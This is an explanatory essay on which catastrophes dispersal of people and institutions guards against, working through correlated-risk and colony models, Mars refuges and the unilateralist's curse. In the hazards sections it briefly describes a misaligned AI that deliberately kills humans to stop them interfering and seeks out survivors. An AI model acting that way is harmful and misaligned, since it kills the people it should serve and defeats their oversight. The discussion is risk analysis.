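# Which catastrophes geographic and institutional dispersal protects against, and which it does not

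## The case for spreading people and institutions out

Dispersal means keeping people, governments and vital systems in many separate places so that no single event destroys them all. Advocates have recommended it as protection against asteroids, volcanic eruptions, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and misaligned artificial intelligence (AI). Their proposals include islands that could close their borders, stocked shelters and self-supporting towns on Mars.

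The same arithmetic supports all of these arguments. If a disaster has a one-in-ten chance of destroying any given place, whatever happens elsewhere, it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of destroying both of two places and a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying all of three.

The argument depends on the words "whatever happens elsewhere". The philosopher Toby Ord explained this condition in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival, when he discussed whether settling other planets would make humanity safe. If the number of settled places keeps growing, and the chance of catastrophe in each is independent of the rest, humanity has a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But Ord wrote that this argument applies only to statistically independent risks. Disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values are partly correlated, because when they strike one planet,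 they become somewhat more likely to strike the others. He called two other risks almost completely correlated. One is unaligned artificial general intelligence, an AI at or above human level whose goals conflict with humanity's. The other is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outward and destroy everything in its path. Ord concluded that settling space would remove the independent risks, but that humanity would have to deal with the others by other means.

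The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected to the word "only", pointing out that correlation weakens the argument by degrees. A second planet would give at least some protection from absolute tyranny, even if tyranny on one world made it more likely on the other. Sempere is right, so the question is how much protection separation still gives, which probability models can estimate. When the correlation is very high, it gives little. If a hazard that destroys one place also destroys the other 99 times in 100, the second place removes a hundredth of the risk.

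How correlated a risk is also depends on the kind of separation. Ord was writing about planets, but countries share an atmosphere, a climate and a trading system, so a risk that is independent between planets can be highly correlated between countries. For example, dust from a large asteroid impact could stop crops from growing all over the Earth, harming both France and Peru, but it would not block sunlight from a colony on Mars.

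### Three things that people call dispersal

Geographic dispersal means putting people, and what they need to live, in places far enough apart that one event need not strike all of them. Institutional dispersal means dividing decisions among governments or organizations that can act without one another's consent. Redundancy means having more than one system able to do the same vital job, so that the job still gets done if one fails. A society can have any of these without the others. For example, a single world government could rule a widely scattered population, and a city could run three separate power stations within range of the same bomb.

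Counting duplicates can overstate how much redundancy there is. *What are the odds?* (2025), a paper on existential risk from AI, explains why this happens with layers of safety. More layers make an accident less likely if they fail independently, but a model may assume four layers when there are really only two. In the paper's example from Covid-19, closing the border and isolating the sick look like two barriers, but they amount to one if both rely on the same faulty test.

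In a common-cause failure, one shared cause brings down several supposedly separate systems. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026), a study of what a lasting settlement in space would require, includes a worked example with such a cause. In that example, making repairs eight times as fast reduced the frequency of losses by a factor of only 1.36, because duplicate robots that depend on the failed service cannot restore it.

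Spreading dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to make a lethal virus, makes extinction more likely, because the error or malice of a single person, state or laboratory may be enough to cause it. Adding refuges has the opposite effect, since all of them must fail before the species dies out. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes the spread of dangerous capabilities as already under way. Ideas, schematics and manufacturing tools now reach individuals and groups across the globe, and one of them might release a home-grown pathogen or try to alter the climate alone.

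Institutional dispersal can protect against some catastrophes while making others more likely. A government free to close its borders without asking anybody may be equally free to build missiles. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) extends this worry to interstellar settlement. The paper accepts that separate space habitats provide redundancy, but it expects settlers around another star to drift from the home system in ideology and technology, and so towards conflict. It argues that this danger grows with time and with every split, and would outweigh the astronomical dangers of staying put, so a civilization would have reason to move all at once. This judgement is speculative, and the paper notes that a saboteur could attack a single migrating craft. Still, distance protects two groups from a shared accident but gives them no reason to keep the peace.

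### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

The value of dispersal depends on which outcome it is meant to prevent. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity within months or years. Many writers put the threshold at 10%, but usage varies. *Climate Endgame* (2022), a paper on the worst outcomes of warming, sets the threshold at a quarter of the world's population, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, and includes events that unfold over decades. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* defines collapse as a steep decline in a society's capacity to perform essential functions such as providing food, housing and security. A society can collapse while most of its members survive, and it may recover.

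An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives a permanent global collapse and a long-lasting global dictatorship as examples that stop short of extinction. Geographic and institutional dispersal need separate treatment because spreading people across continents does not protect them from a dictatorship that rules every continent.

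The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. As The New York Review of Books recounts, Parfit guessed that most people see the greatest moral difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater, because the entire human future depends on the last 1%. A refuge is a place that, by preparation or by nature, can keep a population alive through a global catastrophe and help to rebuild afterwards. It could save the species even if some eight billion people died. Someone who shares Parfit's view will therefore pay a great deal for a refuge, while someone who thinks mainly of the eight billion will want the money to go to prevention.

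*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence, which are prevention, response and resilience. Let *c* be the probability that a risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction. The probability of extinction is *c* × *g* × *e*. Geographic dispersal mainly lowers *e*, and halving *e* halves the probability of extinction, just as halving *c* would. But the probability of a global catastrophe is *c* × *g*, so dispersal lowers that probability only where it also helps people contain a disaster early, for instance when a region closes itself off before an infection arrives.

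Humanity is already fairly dispersed, and sceptics of space settlement emphasise this. *The Economist* called Elon Musk's idea of a Mars colony as a hedge against extinction misplaced, arguing that extinction "requires getting rid of everyone" and that neither diseases nor wars do that. The review *Extinction of the human species* lists the wide range of environments people inhabit among the species' advantages. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that some people live for months without outside contact or keep several years' worth of food.

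The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, an essay replying to *The Economist*, accepts that the chance of natural events causing human extinction is probably not much more than one in a million per year, but considers human-made threats far more likely. Even a disaster that spared the species could destroy civilization and leave the survivors much more vulnerable to the next one. The essay estimates that a second settled world with the same yearly risk would at least halve the total risk to humanity. This holds for independent risks but not for strongly correlated ones. The essay concedes that a malevolent AI would be unlikely to leave one world alone, though it expects distance to give people more time to respond.

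### Five questions to ask about a hazard

Whether separation helps against a particular hazard turns on a handful of its properties.

1. Does it reach every place? Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find three plausible ways for a hazard to kill everyone directly. It can be everywhere at once, like a toxin dispersed through the atmosphere; people can carry it with them, like an infection; or somebody can set out to reach everyone. Failing these, it would need extraordinary luck. A hazard can also finish off the species indirectly, by ruining the environment that people depend on or by destroying an ability that they cannot regain. Avin and colleagues study the route of spread separately from the damage, because a regional crop failure falls far short of a global catastrophe unless something carries the failure further.

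2. How fast does it arrive? Places that a slow hazard reaches late can learn from those it reached early. A pathogen with a long incubation period removes that advantage, since it can travel widely before anyone recognizes the danger, and a cyberattack can cross the world at the speed of digital communication. Speed also decides whether a refuge is ready. Turyshev assumes, for illustration, a 1% chance over a century of losing the Earth's population and a colony with a 90% chance of carrying on afterwards. A colony that is independent from the first day lowers the risk of total loss by 0.90 percentage points. One that needs 30 years to become independent lowers it by 0.63, and one that is finished after the disaster contributes nothing.

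3. Can a place shut it out? A border guard can turn back a traveller but not a cloud of soot. The Oxford Uehiro Centre essay credits Mars with unusual advantages here. The voyage would act as a quarantine, the delay in communication would limit the passage of dangerous information, and an attacker would need interplanetary weapons. Refuges on Earth would have weaker barriers and cost far less.

4. Can the place live without the others? Isolation that keeps a hazard out also keeps supplies out. Jehn (2026), arguing against the private refuge as a survival strategy, cites research on the ten most-used medicines in New Zealand, a country that scores well on many measures of resilience. It makes the ingredients of none of them. Similar research on a typical New Zealand city found that farming its free space would feed about a fifth of the inhabitants. The same test applies off the Earth: in Turyshev's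 terms, a station that lives on regular deliveries is no refuge from a collapse at home. So a place may survive the hazard itself and then fail for want of fuel, fertilizer or drugs.

5. Does the hazard adapt to defences? An asteroid does not look for shelters. A hostile agent can anticipate survival plans and respond to them, which, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note, may make it easier to get through the last layer of defence. One reader of the Oxford Uehiro Centre essay drew the consequence for Mars: anyone able to kill every person on Earth, including those in bunkers and submarines, could send a few warheads to the colony as well. Against such an opponent, a refuge's location and supply lines become targets.

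Most preventive measures address a single known danger, but a self-sufficient and well-isolated refuge may also protect its community from some dangers that nobody has foreseen. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues report disagreement over how much new shelters would add. Some people value permanently staffed underground refuges, while others think they would add little because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide part of the protection.

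### The four hazards

Pandemics spread mainly because people carry the disease. *No Place to Hide?* (2026), a review of what makes regions resilient, lists natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks among their possible origins. Governments can respond with an exclusion or elimination strategy, which aims for zero local transmission by keeping the disease out or ending each outbreak.

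Nuclear weapons destroy the places they hit. A nuclear war may also harm countries that took no part, through nuclear winter, the cooling and darkening that scientists expect if soot from burning cities reaches the upper atmosphere.

Climate change affects the whole planet, but unevenly and over decades, which gives people time to adapt or move. Its effects on food, health and politics can also spread from one region to another.

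A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. In the scenario that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider, such a system deliberately kills humans to stop them from interfering with its objectives. The main reason to place this hazard among the most correlated, as Ord does, is that the system would seek people out.

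## Probability models of separated populations

If people live at *n* sites, and independent disasters destroy each site with probability *p* over some period, the probability of losing every site is *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.1 and ten sites, that probability is one in ten billion. This estimate is too low for any real group of settlements, because long before there are ten sites, a single disaster that destroys them all becomes more likely than a separate disaster destroying each one.

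### Adding a shared cause

Nuclear engineers ran into the same problem with backup equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides, date the first guideline on modelling it to a reactor safety study that the US nuclear regulator published in 1975. The simplest method on their list is the beta-factor model, which divides the risk to each site into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that destroy all the sites together, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes that strike each site separately. The probability of losing everything is then approximately

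β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

The first term is the chance of a shared disaster. The second is the chance that separate disasters happen to destroy every site in the same period. With *p* = 0.1, the formula gives these probabilities of losing all the sites:

| Number of sites | No shared risk (β = 0) | A tenth shared (β = 0.1) | Nine tenths shared (β = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 | 0.0901 |
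| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 | 0.0900 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |

Three sites that share a tenth of their risk are about eleven times as likely to all fail as three independent ones. If they share nine tenths, three sites are hardly safer than one. Adding sites never brings the total below β*p*, because the first term does not depend on *n*. Even a small shared risk matters when the sites are otherwise very safe. Ten independent sites, each with a one-in-a-hundred risk, would all fail with probability 10⁻²⁰, but if they share one hundredth of that risk, that probability rises to about one in ten thousand.

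When three sites share a tenth of their risk, halving the shared part reduces the probability of total loss more than building a fourth site does. A fourth site lowers that probability from 0.0107 to 0.0101, while halving the shared part, perhaps by giving the sites separate suppliers, lowers it to 0.0059.

The model treats a shared cause as all or nothing, but a pandemic might reach nine islands and miss the tenth. Rausand and Lundteigen also list a binomial failure rate model, in which a shared shock can destroy some units and spare others. When a shock can spare some sites, adding more sites keeps reducing the chance of losing them all, though by less than if the risks were independent. The floor of β*p* therefore applies only to causes that destroy every site.

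The other weakness is that nobody knows β for a global catastrophe. The risk to any one site is *p* whatever the value of β, so the share of that risk it has in common with other sites cannot be estimated from its history of disasters alone. Engineers can count how often pumps fail together, but no such record exists for civilizations, so an estimate has to come from knowledge of how the hazard works.

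Over many periods, small differences in β produce large differences in the chance of survival. Suppose each period is a century, *p* stays at 0.1, and survivors resettle every lost site before the next century. Three independent sites then have a 95% chance of lasting fifty centuries. If they share a tenth of the risk, the chance is 58%, and if they share nine tenths, it is below 1%, close to the 0.5% for a single site. Resettlement matters as much as independence here, because without it the chance that any of three independent sites lasts fifty centuries is only 1.5%.

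### Colonies that fail and resettle

*Dispersion as a Survival Strategy* (Vargas Junior, Machado and Roldán-Correa, 2018) presents a mathematical model of biological populations that includes resettlement. A colony starts with one individual and gains new members at an average rate of λ per unit of time. Disasters strike the colony at random, on average once per unit of time, and each individual has a probability *p* of surviving a disaster.

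A "binomial" disaster strikes every individual at once, and each survives or dies independently of the others. A "geometric" disaster strikes individuals one after another and stops at the first survivor. Vargas Junior and colleagues suggest that the geometric model may suit some epidemics, or a predator that kills until it is satisfied.

A single colony that faces binomial disasters always dies out eventually, however large λ is, because its losses grow with its size while its gains do not. A colony of *i* members loses (1 − *p*)*i* of them in an average disaster and gains λ between disasters, so it tends to shrink once *i* exceeds λ/(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.4 and λ = 2, that happens above about three members, so the colony stays small until some disaster kills every member. Adding even a few binomial disasters to a series of geometric ones makes extinction certain.

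This result depends on births arriving at a fixed rate, so it is not a forecast for humanity on one planet. Human populations can grow in proportion to their numbers, and a colony that did so could outgrow its losses.

In the dispersed version, every survivor of a disaster leaves to found a new colony. A colony has an average of λ + 1 members, including its founder, when disaster strikes. In a binomial disaster, each member survives with probability *p*, so a colony produces an average of *p*(λ + 1) new colonies. The population has a chance of lasting forever if *p*(λ + 1) is greater than 1, and otherwise it is certain to die out.

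With *p* = 0.4 and λ = 2, each colony leaves 1.2 successors on average, which meets the condition. The probability of extinction is (1 − *p*)/(λ*p*) = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, whereas extinction would be certain without dispersal. Much of the risk comes from the first disaster, which has a one-in-three chance of leaving no survivors. Starting with more colonies lowers the probability of extinction, and a population that began with ten would die out with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06.

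Dispersal can also make survival harder when disasters are geometric and few sites are available. In a restricted version of the model, survivors can move only to a few neighbouring sites, and if several choose the same site, one succeeds and the rest die. With *m* neighbouring sites, dispersal lowers the growth rate the population needs to survive only if *p* is below 1 − 1/(*m* − 1). This limit is one half for three neighbouring sites and three quarters for five. Individuals hardy enough to exceed the limit do better by staying together.

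Vargas Junior, Machado and Roldán-Correa (2020), in *Evaluating Dispersion Strategies in Growth Models Subject to Geometric Catastrophes*, then compared different ways of spreading out. For *p* = 0.4 and λ = 2, the formulas from the two papers give the following results under geometric disasters:

| What the survivors do | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| Stay together | 0.75 |
| Choose at random between two new sites | 1 |
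| Fill as many of two new sites as possible | 0.75 |
| Choose at random among three new sites | 0.69 |
| Fill as many of three new sites as possible | 0.55 |
| Each found a colony, with unlimited room | 0.50 |

With two new sites, the best form of dispersal only equals staying together, whatever the values of *p* and λ. Vargas Junior and colleagues called this equality a big surprise and had no intuitive explanation for it. With three sites, whether dispersal is better depends on those values. If *p* rises to 0.8, survivors who choose sites at random die out with probability 0.138, compared with 0.125 for those who stay together.

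They attribute the pattern to three effects. A population in *n* colonies suffers *n* times as many disasters as a population in one, and a disaster is more likely to wipe out a small colony than a large one, but several colonies offer several chances of survival. The rule that rivals for a site die makes careless spreading more harmful. A human population that split into groups too small to withstand a bad year could therefore put itself in greater danger, even if no disaster ever struck more than one group.

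Dispersal can also shorten the life of a population that is certain to die out either way. Vargas Junior, Machado and Roldán-Correa (2023) calculated average times to extinction in *Extinction Time in Growth Models Subject to Geometric Catastrophes*. With λ = 1, two new sites and the best possible spread, dispersal raises the average from 1.25 to 1.30 units of time when *p* = 0.1, but lowers it from 5 to 3.8 when *p* = 0.4.

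In all of these models, disasters strike each colony independently, which amounts to setting β at zero. If a disaster occasionally killed everyone in every colony at once, extinction would be certain in the long run for any *p* and any λ. If such disasters came once in a hundred units of time on average, the population's expected survival time would be at most a hundred units. The condition *p*(λ + 1) > 1 fits local floods and crop failures, but it does not show that a population could survive a hazard that reaches every colony.

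### When rescuers carry the disease

The travellers needed for resettlement can also spread infection. Ecologists have studied this trade-off in metapopulations, groups of local populations that exchange migrants. A metapopulation can outlive each of its parts because migrants refill sites where the local population has died out, which is called the rescue effect. In 1996 the ecologist George Hess modelled what happens when migrants also carry a disease.

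*The dynamics of disease in a metapopulation* (North and Godfray, 2017) sets out the model and extends it. Each site is empty, healthy or infected, and infected populations die out faster than healthy ones. More movement between sites raises the amount of disease because infected migrants bring it to healthy sites, and because healthy and infected migrants fill empty sites, which gives the disease more populations to infect.

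An example shows how the balance shifts. Park (2012), in *Infectious disease in animal metapopulations*, used extinction rates of 1 for healthy sites and 2 for infected ones, and gave infected arrivals a one-in-two chance of infecting a healthy site. With those values, Hess's equations give the following long-run results as the movement rate rises:

| Movement rate | Occupied sites without the disease | Occupied sites with the disease |
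|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 6 | 83% | 67% |

Up to a migration rate of 3, the disease cannot establish itself, and more contact only helps the species. Between 3 and 4, the disease spreads, and a quarter of the occupied sites are lost. Above 4, migrants refill sites fast enough for the number of occupied sites to recover, but it stays below the level of a healthy metapopulation. The disease does not exterminate the species in this example, but Park points out that a smaller metapopulation is more vulnerable to other causes of extinction.

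The disease needs more movement than its hosts do. In the example, it needs a rate of 3 and they need a rate of 1. North and Godfray conclude that a disease is unlikely to invade very fragile metapopulations, whose members move barely enough for the metapopulation to persist, and drive them to extinction. They also found that a pathogen that spreads only over short distances tends to advance more slowly after it arrives, because infected populations end up surrounded by other infected populations.

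Park added other routes of infection to the model. Some pathogens survive for a time in water, soil or caves, and others keep arriving from a different host species. When a disease spreads only by these routes, more movement always increases the number of occupied sites, because isolation cannot keep the disease out and only keeps away migrants that could rescue a population. When the disease also travels with the migrants, the outcome depends on which route dominates. Cutting links between populations can therefore help only against a hazard that spreads through those links.

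A more detailed wildlife simulation, in *Metamodels for Transdisciplinary Analysis of Wildlife Population Dynamics*, gave a similar result. Without disease, the fragmented populations did worse. With disease, those that exchanged many animals suffered severe declines at once. The infection largely disappeared after about ten years, but occasional reinfection from outside kept the average size of these populations low. The least connected populations escaped the sharp decline, but the simulation left out inbreeding, which would have harmed them.

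Animals in these models move at a fixed rate regardless of conditions, but people can stop travelling during an outbreak and resume afterwards. This gives them some of the protection of isolation without permanently giving up rescue.

### A refuge on Mars

A settlement on another planet would have less contact with Earth than any island has with its neighbours. Turyshev (October 2026) gives a formula for how much protection it would add. If Pr(*E*) is the probability that Earth permanently loses its population within some period, and *q* is the probability that the settlement carries on given that loss, the settlement lowers the probability of human extinction by Pr(*E*) × *q*.

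This holds without assuming independence, because *q* already includes the effect of any risk the two worlds share. In the beta-factor model, if each world has a one-in-ten risk, *q* falls from about 0.82 when they share a tenth of that risk to about 0.10 when they share nine tenths.

Turyshev names pathogens, software, command systems, conflict and astronomical events as possible links between the two. Dependence on supplies from Earth also lowers *q*.

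The settlement must also become independent before the catastrophe. In Turyshev's example from the previous section, a 30-year delay cut the gain from 0.90 to 0.63 percentage points, because the settlement could help in only 70 of the 100 years. A 60-year delay would cut the gain to 0.36 percentage points.

Turyshev gives no date by which a Mars settlement could survive alone. He considers a first human expedition within 10 to 20 years possible but optimistic, with lasting occupation and industry following decades later. Increasing the number of people a settlement can support tenfold takes 46 years at 5% growth a year and 23 years at 10%. A settlement of 1,000 people that grew by 1% a year would need about 1,800 tonnes of new and replacement equipment annually, and making it on Mars would raise average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. Launch opportunities come every 26 months,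 so one missed delivery would leave more than four years between arrivals.

It is harder to predict when the biological obstacles will be overcome. Gravity on Mars is 0.38 times that on Earth. In the mouse experiments that Turyshev cites, the lowest level tested that preserved certain measures of muscle was 0.67 times Earth's gravity. This result does not set a limit for humans, but nobody yet knows whether people could bear and raise healthy children on Mars. A colony that cannot replace its members will eventually die out, regardless of what it can manufacture.

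A colony could, however, protect against some hazards before it is fully independent. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, an essay posted on an effective altruism forum, points out that a colony able to last a few years without Earth might still repopulate it after a nuclear winter or a pandemic had killed everyone on the surface. The colony would therefore be useful sooner, provided that the colonists kept the means to return and Earth became habitable again before their supplies ran out.

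Even a timely and robust colony has to do better than the alternatives on Earth. Let *e* be the share of the same risk that prevention or a refuge on Earth would remove. Mars has an advantage of Pr(*E*) × (*q* − *e*). This advantage must justify the colony's extra cost, after allowing for other benefits, such as science, and any new dangers the programme creates. In Turyshev's example, the extra cost is a thousandth of the value society places on avoiding the loss, and *e* is 0.5. A colony with *q* = 0.9 is then worth building if the risk to Earth exceeds 0.25%. With *q* = 0.6, the risk must exceed 1%. If *q* is no higher than *e*, the colony has no advantage as a refuge.

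These figures assume that the colony is ready at once. If it takes 30 years of the century to become independent, its average *q* drops from 0.9 to 0.63, and the risk to Earth would have to exceed about 0.77%, assuming that the measures on Earth work from the beginning. All of these inputs are illustrative, but a shelter on Earth has the lasting advantage of normal gravity, air pressure and accessible water. Some hazards also have cheaper remedies than settlement. In a NASA test, a spacecraft struck a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by 33 minutes, so deflection is an alternative for asteroids detected early enough.

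The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection, about the size of the benefit, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). He examines the idea that humanity is passing through a dangerous period and will be much safer once it has settled other planets. People who think that present risk is very high often need this idea, because without it they cannot expect a long future. If every century has the same value and carries a 20% risk of extinction, the expected future is worth only four centuries, compared with nearly a thousand at a risk of 0.1%.

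So the risk has to fall steeply. Suppose the dangerous period lasts two centuries, with a 20% risk in each. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 1.6 centuries of human life if the later risk is 1% per century, and 160 centuries if it is 0.01%. The second case requires the risk per century to fall by a factor of 2,000.

Thorstad argues that settling other planets cannot greatly reduce total existential risk any time soon. He accepts that it would greatly reduce natural risks, since two planets are very unlikely to suffer asteroid impacts or supervolcanic eruptions in quick succession. But Ord, whose estimates he uses, puts natural existential risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, climate risk at one in a thousand and the total at one in six. If settlement removed all natural and climate risk, the total would fall only from about 16.7% to 16.6%. Most of the remaining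 risk comes from engineered pathogens and misaligned AI, and Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists would be safe from either. He accepts that a civilization spread over many light years might have years of warning, but building one would take millennia.

The essay on civilization after a catastrophe starts from a more hopeful assumption. It represents the future as a chain of stages, from a struggle for survival through industry to settlement of other stars, with a probability for each move between them. The total risk falls as the number of self-sustaining settlements grows, and the essay's guess is that three to five would provide nearly all the safety available. The beta-factor model supports that number, since the independent part of the risk almost vanishes by the third or fifth site. The shared part remains, and the essay does not estimate it.

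The strength of Thorstad's objection depends on how much of the risk the worlds share. If two worlds each face a one-in-six risk and share nine tenths of it, the second world lowers the probability of losing everyone from 16.7% to 15.0%. That is a large benefit by the standards of most safety measures, so a colony would still have value even if his objection is correct. But lowering the probability to one in ten thousand would require the shared part to be no more than about 0.06% of each world's risk, no matter how many worlds people settled.

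## Models in which more independent actors raise the risk

The calculations so far counted the places that a disaster might destroy, but the number of people able to cause one matters too. Suppose that *E* actors can each set off a global disaster, and that each does so with probability *P* in any year. The chance that all of them refrain is (1 − *P*)ᴱ, so the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − *P*)ᴱ

With 1,000 actors and a *P* of one in a million, the risk is about 0.1% a year, or 9.5% a century. A single actor with the same *P* would pose a risk of 0.01% a century.

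### How long a civilization lasts

The physician John Sotos used this formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018) to estimate how long a technically advanced society survives its own inventions. An actor can be a person, a group or a state, and *P* covers every cause that leads an actor to trigger the disaster, including hatred, mental illness, incompetence and unsafe design. The median lifetime is roughly 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. In the example above, the median is about 700 years, but the risk reaches 1% after ten years and 5% after 51.

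Sotos estimated that *E* is about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia, and feared that biotechnology would raise it enormously. To get a rough idea of how many people have relevant skills, he counted the names on papers about genetic techniques and found almost 180,000 that appeared on five or more in eight years. He also imagined a million hospital employees routinely writing genetic programs and packaging them into viruses to treat patients. If each of them could end civilization, *P* would have to be less than one in a billion to keep the risk below 1% over ten years.

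These figures count people with the relevant skills, and Sotos accepts that far fewer actually engineer organisms. *P* is also unknown. At a risk of 9.5% a century, about nine in ten centuries would pass without a disaster, so we cannot infer from the absence of one so far whether *P* is one in a million or much lower.

The model assumes that all actors have the same *P*, that *E* and *P* stay constant, that the actors decide independently, and that the first attempt always succeeds. Letting *P* vary between actors changes the total risk very little, but it changes how best to reduce it. If one actor in a group of 1,000 has a yearly probability of one in 1,000 and the others have none, the risk is still 9.5% a century. Stopping that actor removes all of the risk, while disarming half of the actors at random has only a 50% chance of removing it.

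If the number of actors, *E*, grows by 1% a year, the median lifetime in the example falls from about 700 years to about 210. Defences reduce *E*, because an actor whose weapon no longer works does not count towards it. Sotos doubts that defences can keep up, since each new pathogen may need its own remedy, and people must develop, manufacture and distribute it before the infection takes hold.

Correlation between actors lowers the risk, even though correlation between sites made them less safe. One trigger is enough to cause the catastrophe, so a second at the same moment adds nothing, and 1,000 actors who always acted together would be no more dangerous than one. Sotos wrote that replacing *P* with a spread of values around the same average would lower the chance of survival. That holds if *P* differs between actors, but not if they all share one uncertain value. Suppose there is a one-in-ten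 chance that *P* is one in 100,000 for every actor, and otherwise it is zero. The average is still one in a million, but the risk over a century falls from 9.5% to 6.3%.

Actors may also police one another. If three agencies each detect half of all plots, independently of the others, only an eighth of the plots succeed, and the risk in the example falls to about 1.2% a century. Independent institutions therefore help when their task is to catch attempts. Deterrence can lower *P* for governments that fear retaliation, and if *P* were inversely proportional to *E*, extra governments would add no risk. But deterrence does not prevent accidents or stop people who are willing to die, and a government that fears attack may strike first, which raises *P*.

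### The most optimistic judge decides

More independent actors can raise the risk even when all of them mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty nations that all want what is best for the world and could each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead. The nation with the highest estimate therefore determines the outcome, and its estimate is likely to be too high. Bostrom and his co-authors named this effect the unilateralist's curse.

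In their model, each agent's estimate is the project's true value plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, the project is harmful, but a single agent has a 16% chance of judging it beneficial. When any agent can act alone, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to about half with four agents, 58% with five and 97% with twenty. If the five agents decided by majority vote instead, the chance of approving the project would be only 3%, below the 16% for a single agent.

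Giving every agent a veto creates the opposite error, in which one agent's misjudgment blocks a worthwhile project. If the project's true value is +1 and five agents each hold a veto, at least one will block it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

Agents who cannot vote or communicate can still protect themselves by requiring a higher estimate of a project's value before they act. If the true values of projects also follow a normal distribution, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. Laws can help within a country, but when nations set their own rules, the most permissive nation decides whether a project can go ahead. Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves, as in 1974, when American microbiologists suspended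 research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until a conference at Asilomar the following year agreed on guidelines.

A forum post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, objects that a rational agent would not act on its own estimate alone, because its decision matters only if everyone else has declined, and their refusal is evidence that the project is bad. The threshold rule rests on the same reasoning, so the disagreement is about how people behave in practice. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. Participants generally acted alone too often. Fear of sole responsibility for a bad result reduced this excess mainly when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, conditions that fit a handful of governments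 better than thousands of laboratories.

Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes a concession in the original paper. Bostrom and his co-authors admit that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that their principle seems to condemn Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that successes may simply be more memorable than failures, and that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority for other reasons. As an objection to the principle, this history is strong for leaks, inventions and other acts that do limited damage. It is much weaker for the release of a pathogen, because many useful acts of defiance cannot make up for one that kills most of humanity.

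### When one success or one failure is enough

Whether independent governments help depends partly on the task. A public good is a benefit that people enjoy whether or not they helped to provide it. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished several kinds, including best-shot goods, where the largest single contribution determines how much everybody gets, and weakest-link goods, where the smallest does.

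Scott Barrett applied the distinction to countries in *Why Cooperate?*, a book on global public goods. Jonathan Anomaly's 2009 review of the book gives asteroid deflection as an example of a task that one capable country can do for all. Eradicating polio needs every country, so a failed state can undo the work of the rest. Slowing climate change lies between the two because it depends on the combined effort of the large emitters and hardly at all on small ones such as Monaco.

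Inventing a vaccine is close to a best-shot task, and preventing any escape of a dangerous pathogen is a weakest-link task. Suppose each government independently has a 20% chance of developing the vaccine and a 95% chance of containing the pathogens in its own laboratories.

| Number of governments | At least one develops a vaccine | All contain their pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95% |
| 5 | 67% | 77% |
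| 10 | 89% | 60% |
| 20 | 99% | 36% |

Adding governments improves the first result but worsens the second. The vaccine figures are too optimistic if the disease is hard to vaccinate against, because then all the programmes are likely to fail together.

Incentives partly offset this pattern. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall short by less for weakest-link goods than for ordinary public goods, and by more for best-shot goods. A country that neglects a weakest-link task also harms itself, and no other country can make up the difference, whereas a country that wants a vaccine may wait for another to pay for it. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this prediction in the laboratory and found strong support for it.

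Yet Sandler (2020), in an article on Covid-19, expected best-shot tasks to go better than weakest-link ones. The two views are compatible if the obstacle is a lack of ability. A poor country may badly want to contain an outbreak but lack the laboratories or money, while a vaccine needs only one country that is able and willing to develop it. Countries can also be unwilling to act. Barrett (2016), in *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, used game theory to identify situations in which rational countries bring about a disaster that all of them would rather avoid.

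*The Corona-Pandemic*, a study of how governments could coordinate against Covid-19, similarly describes how one country that relaxes its controls and provokes an outbreak puts all the others at risk. But a country that can close its borders in time no longer depends on the least careful government abroad. Independence therefore makes the disease more likely to escape containment, but it also gives some places a way to survive the outbreak.

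### Would space settlements fight?

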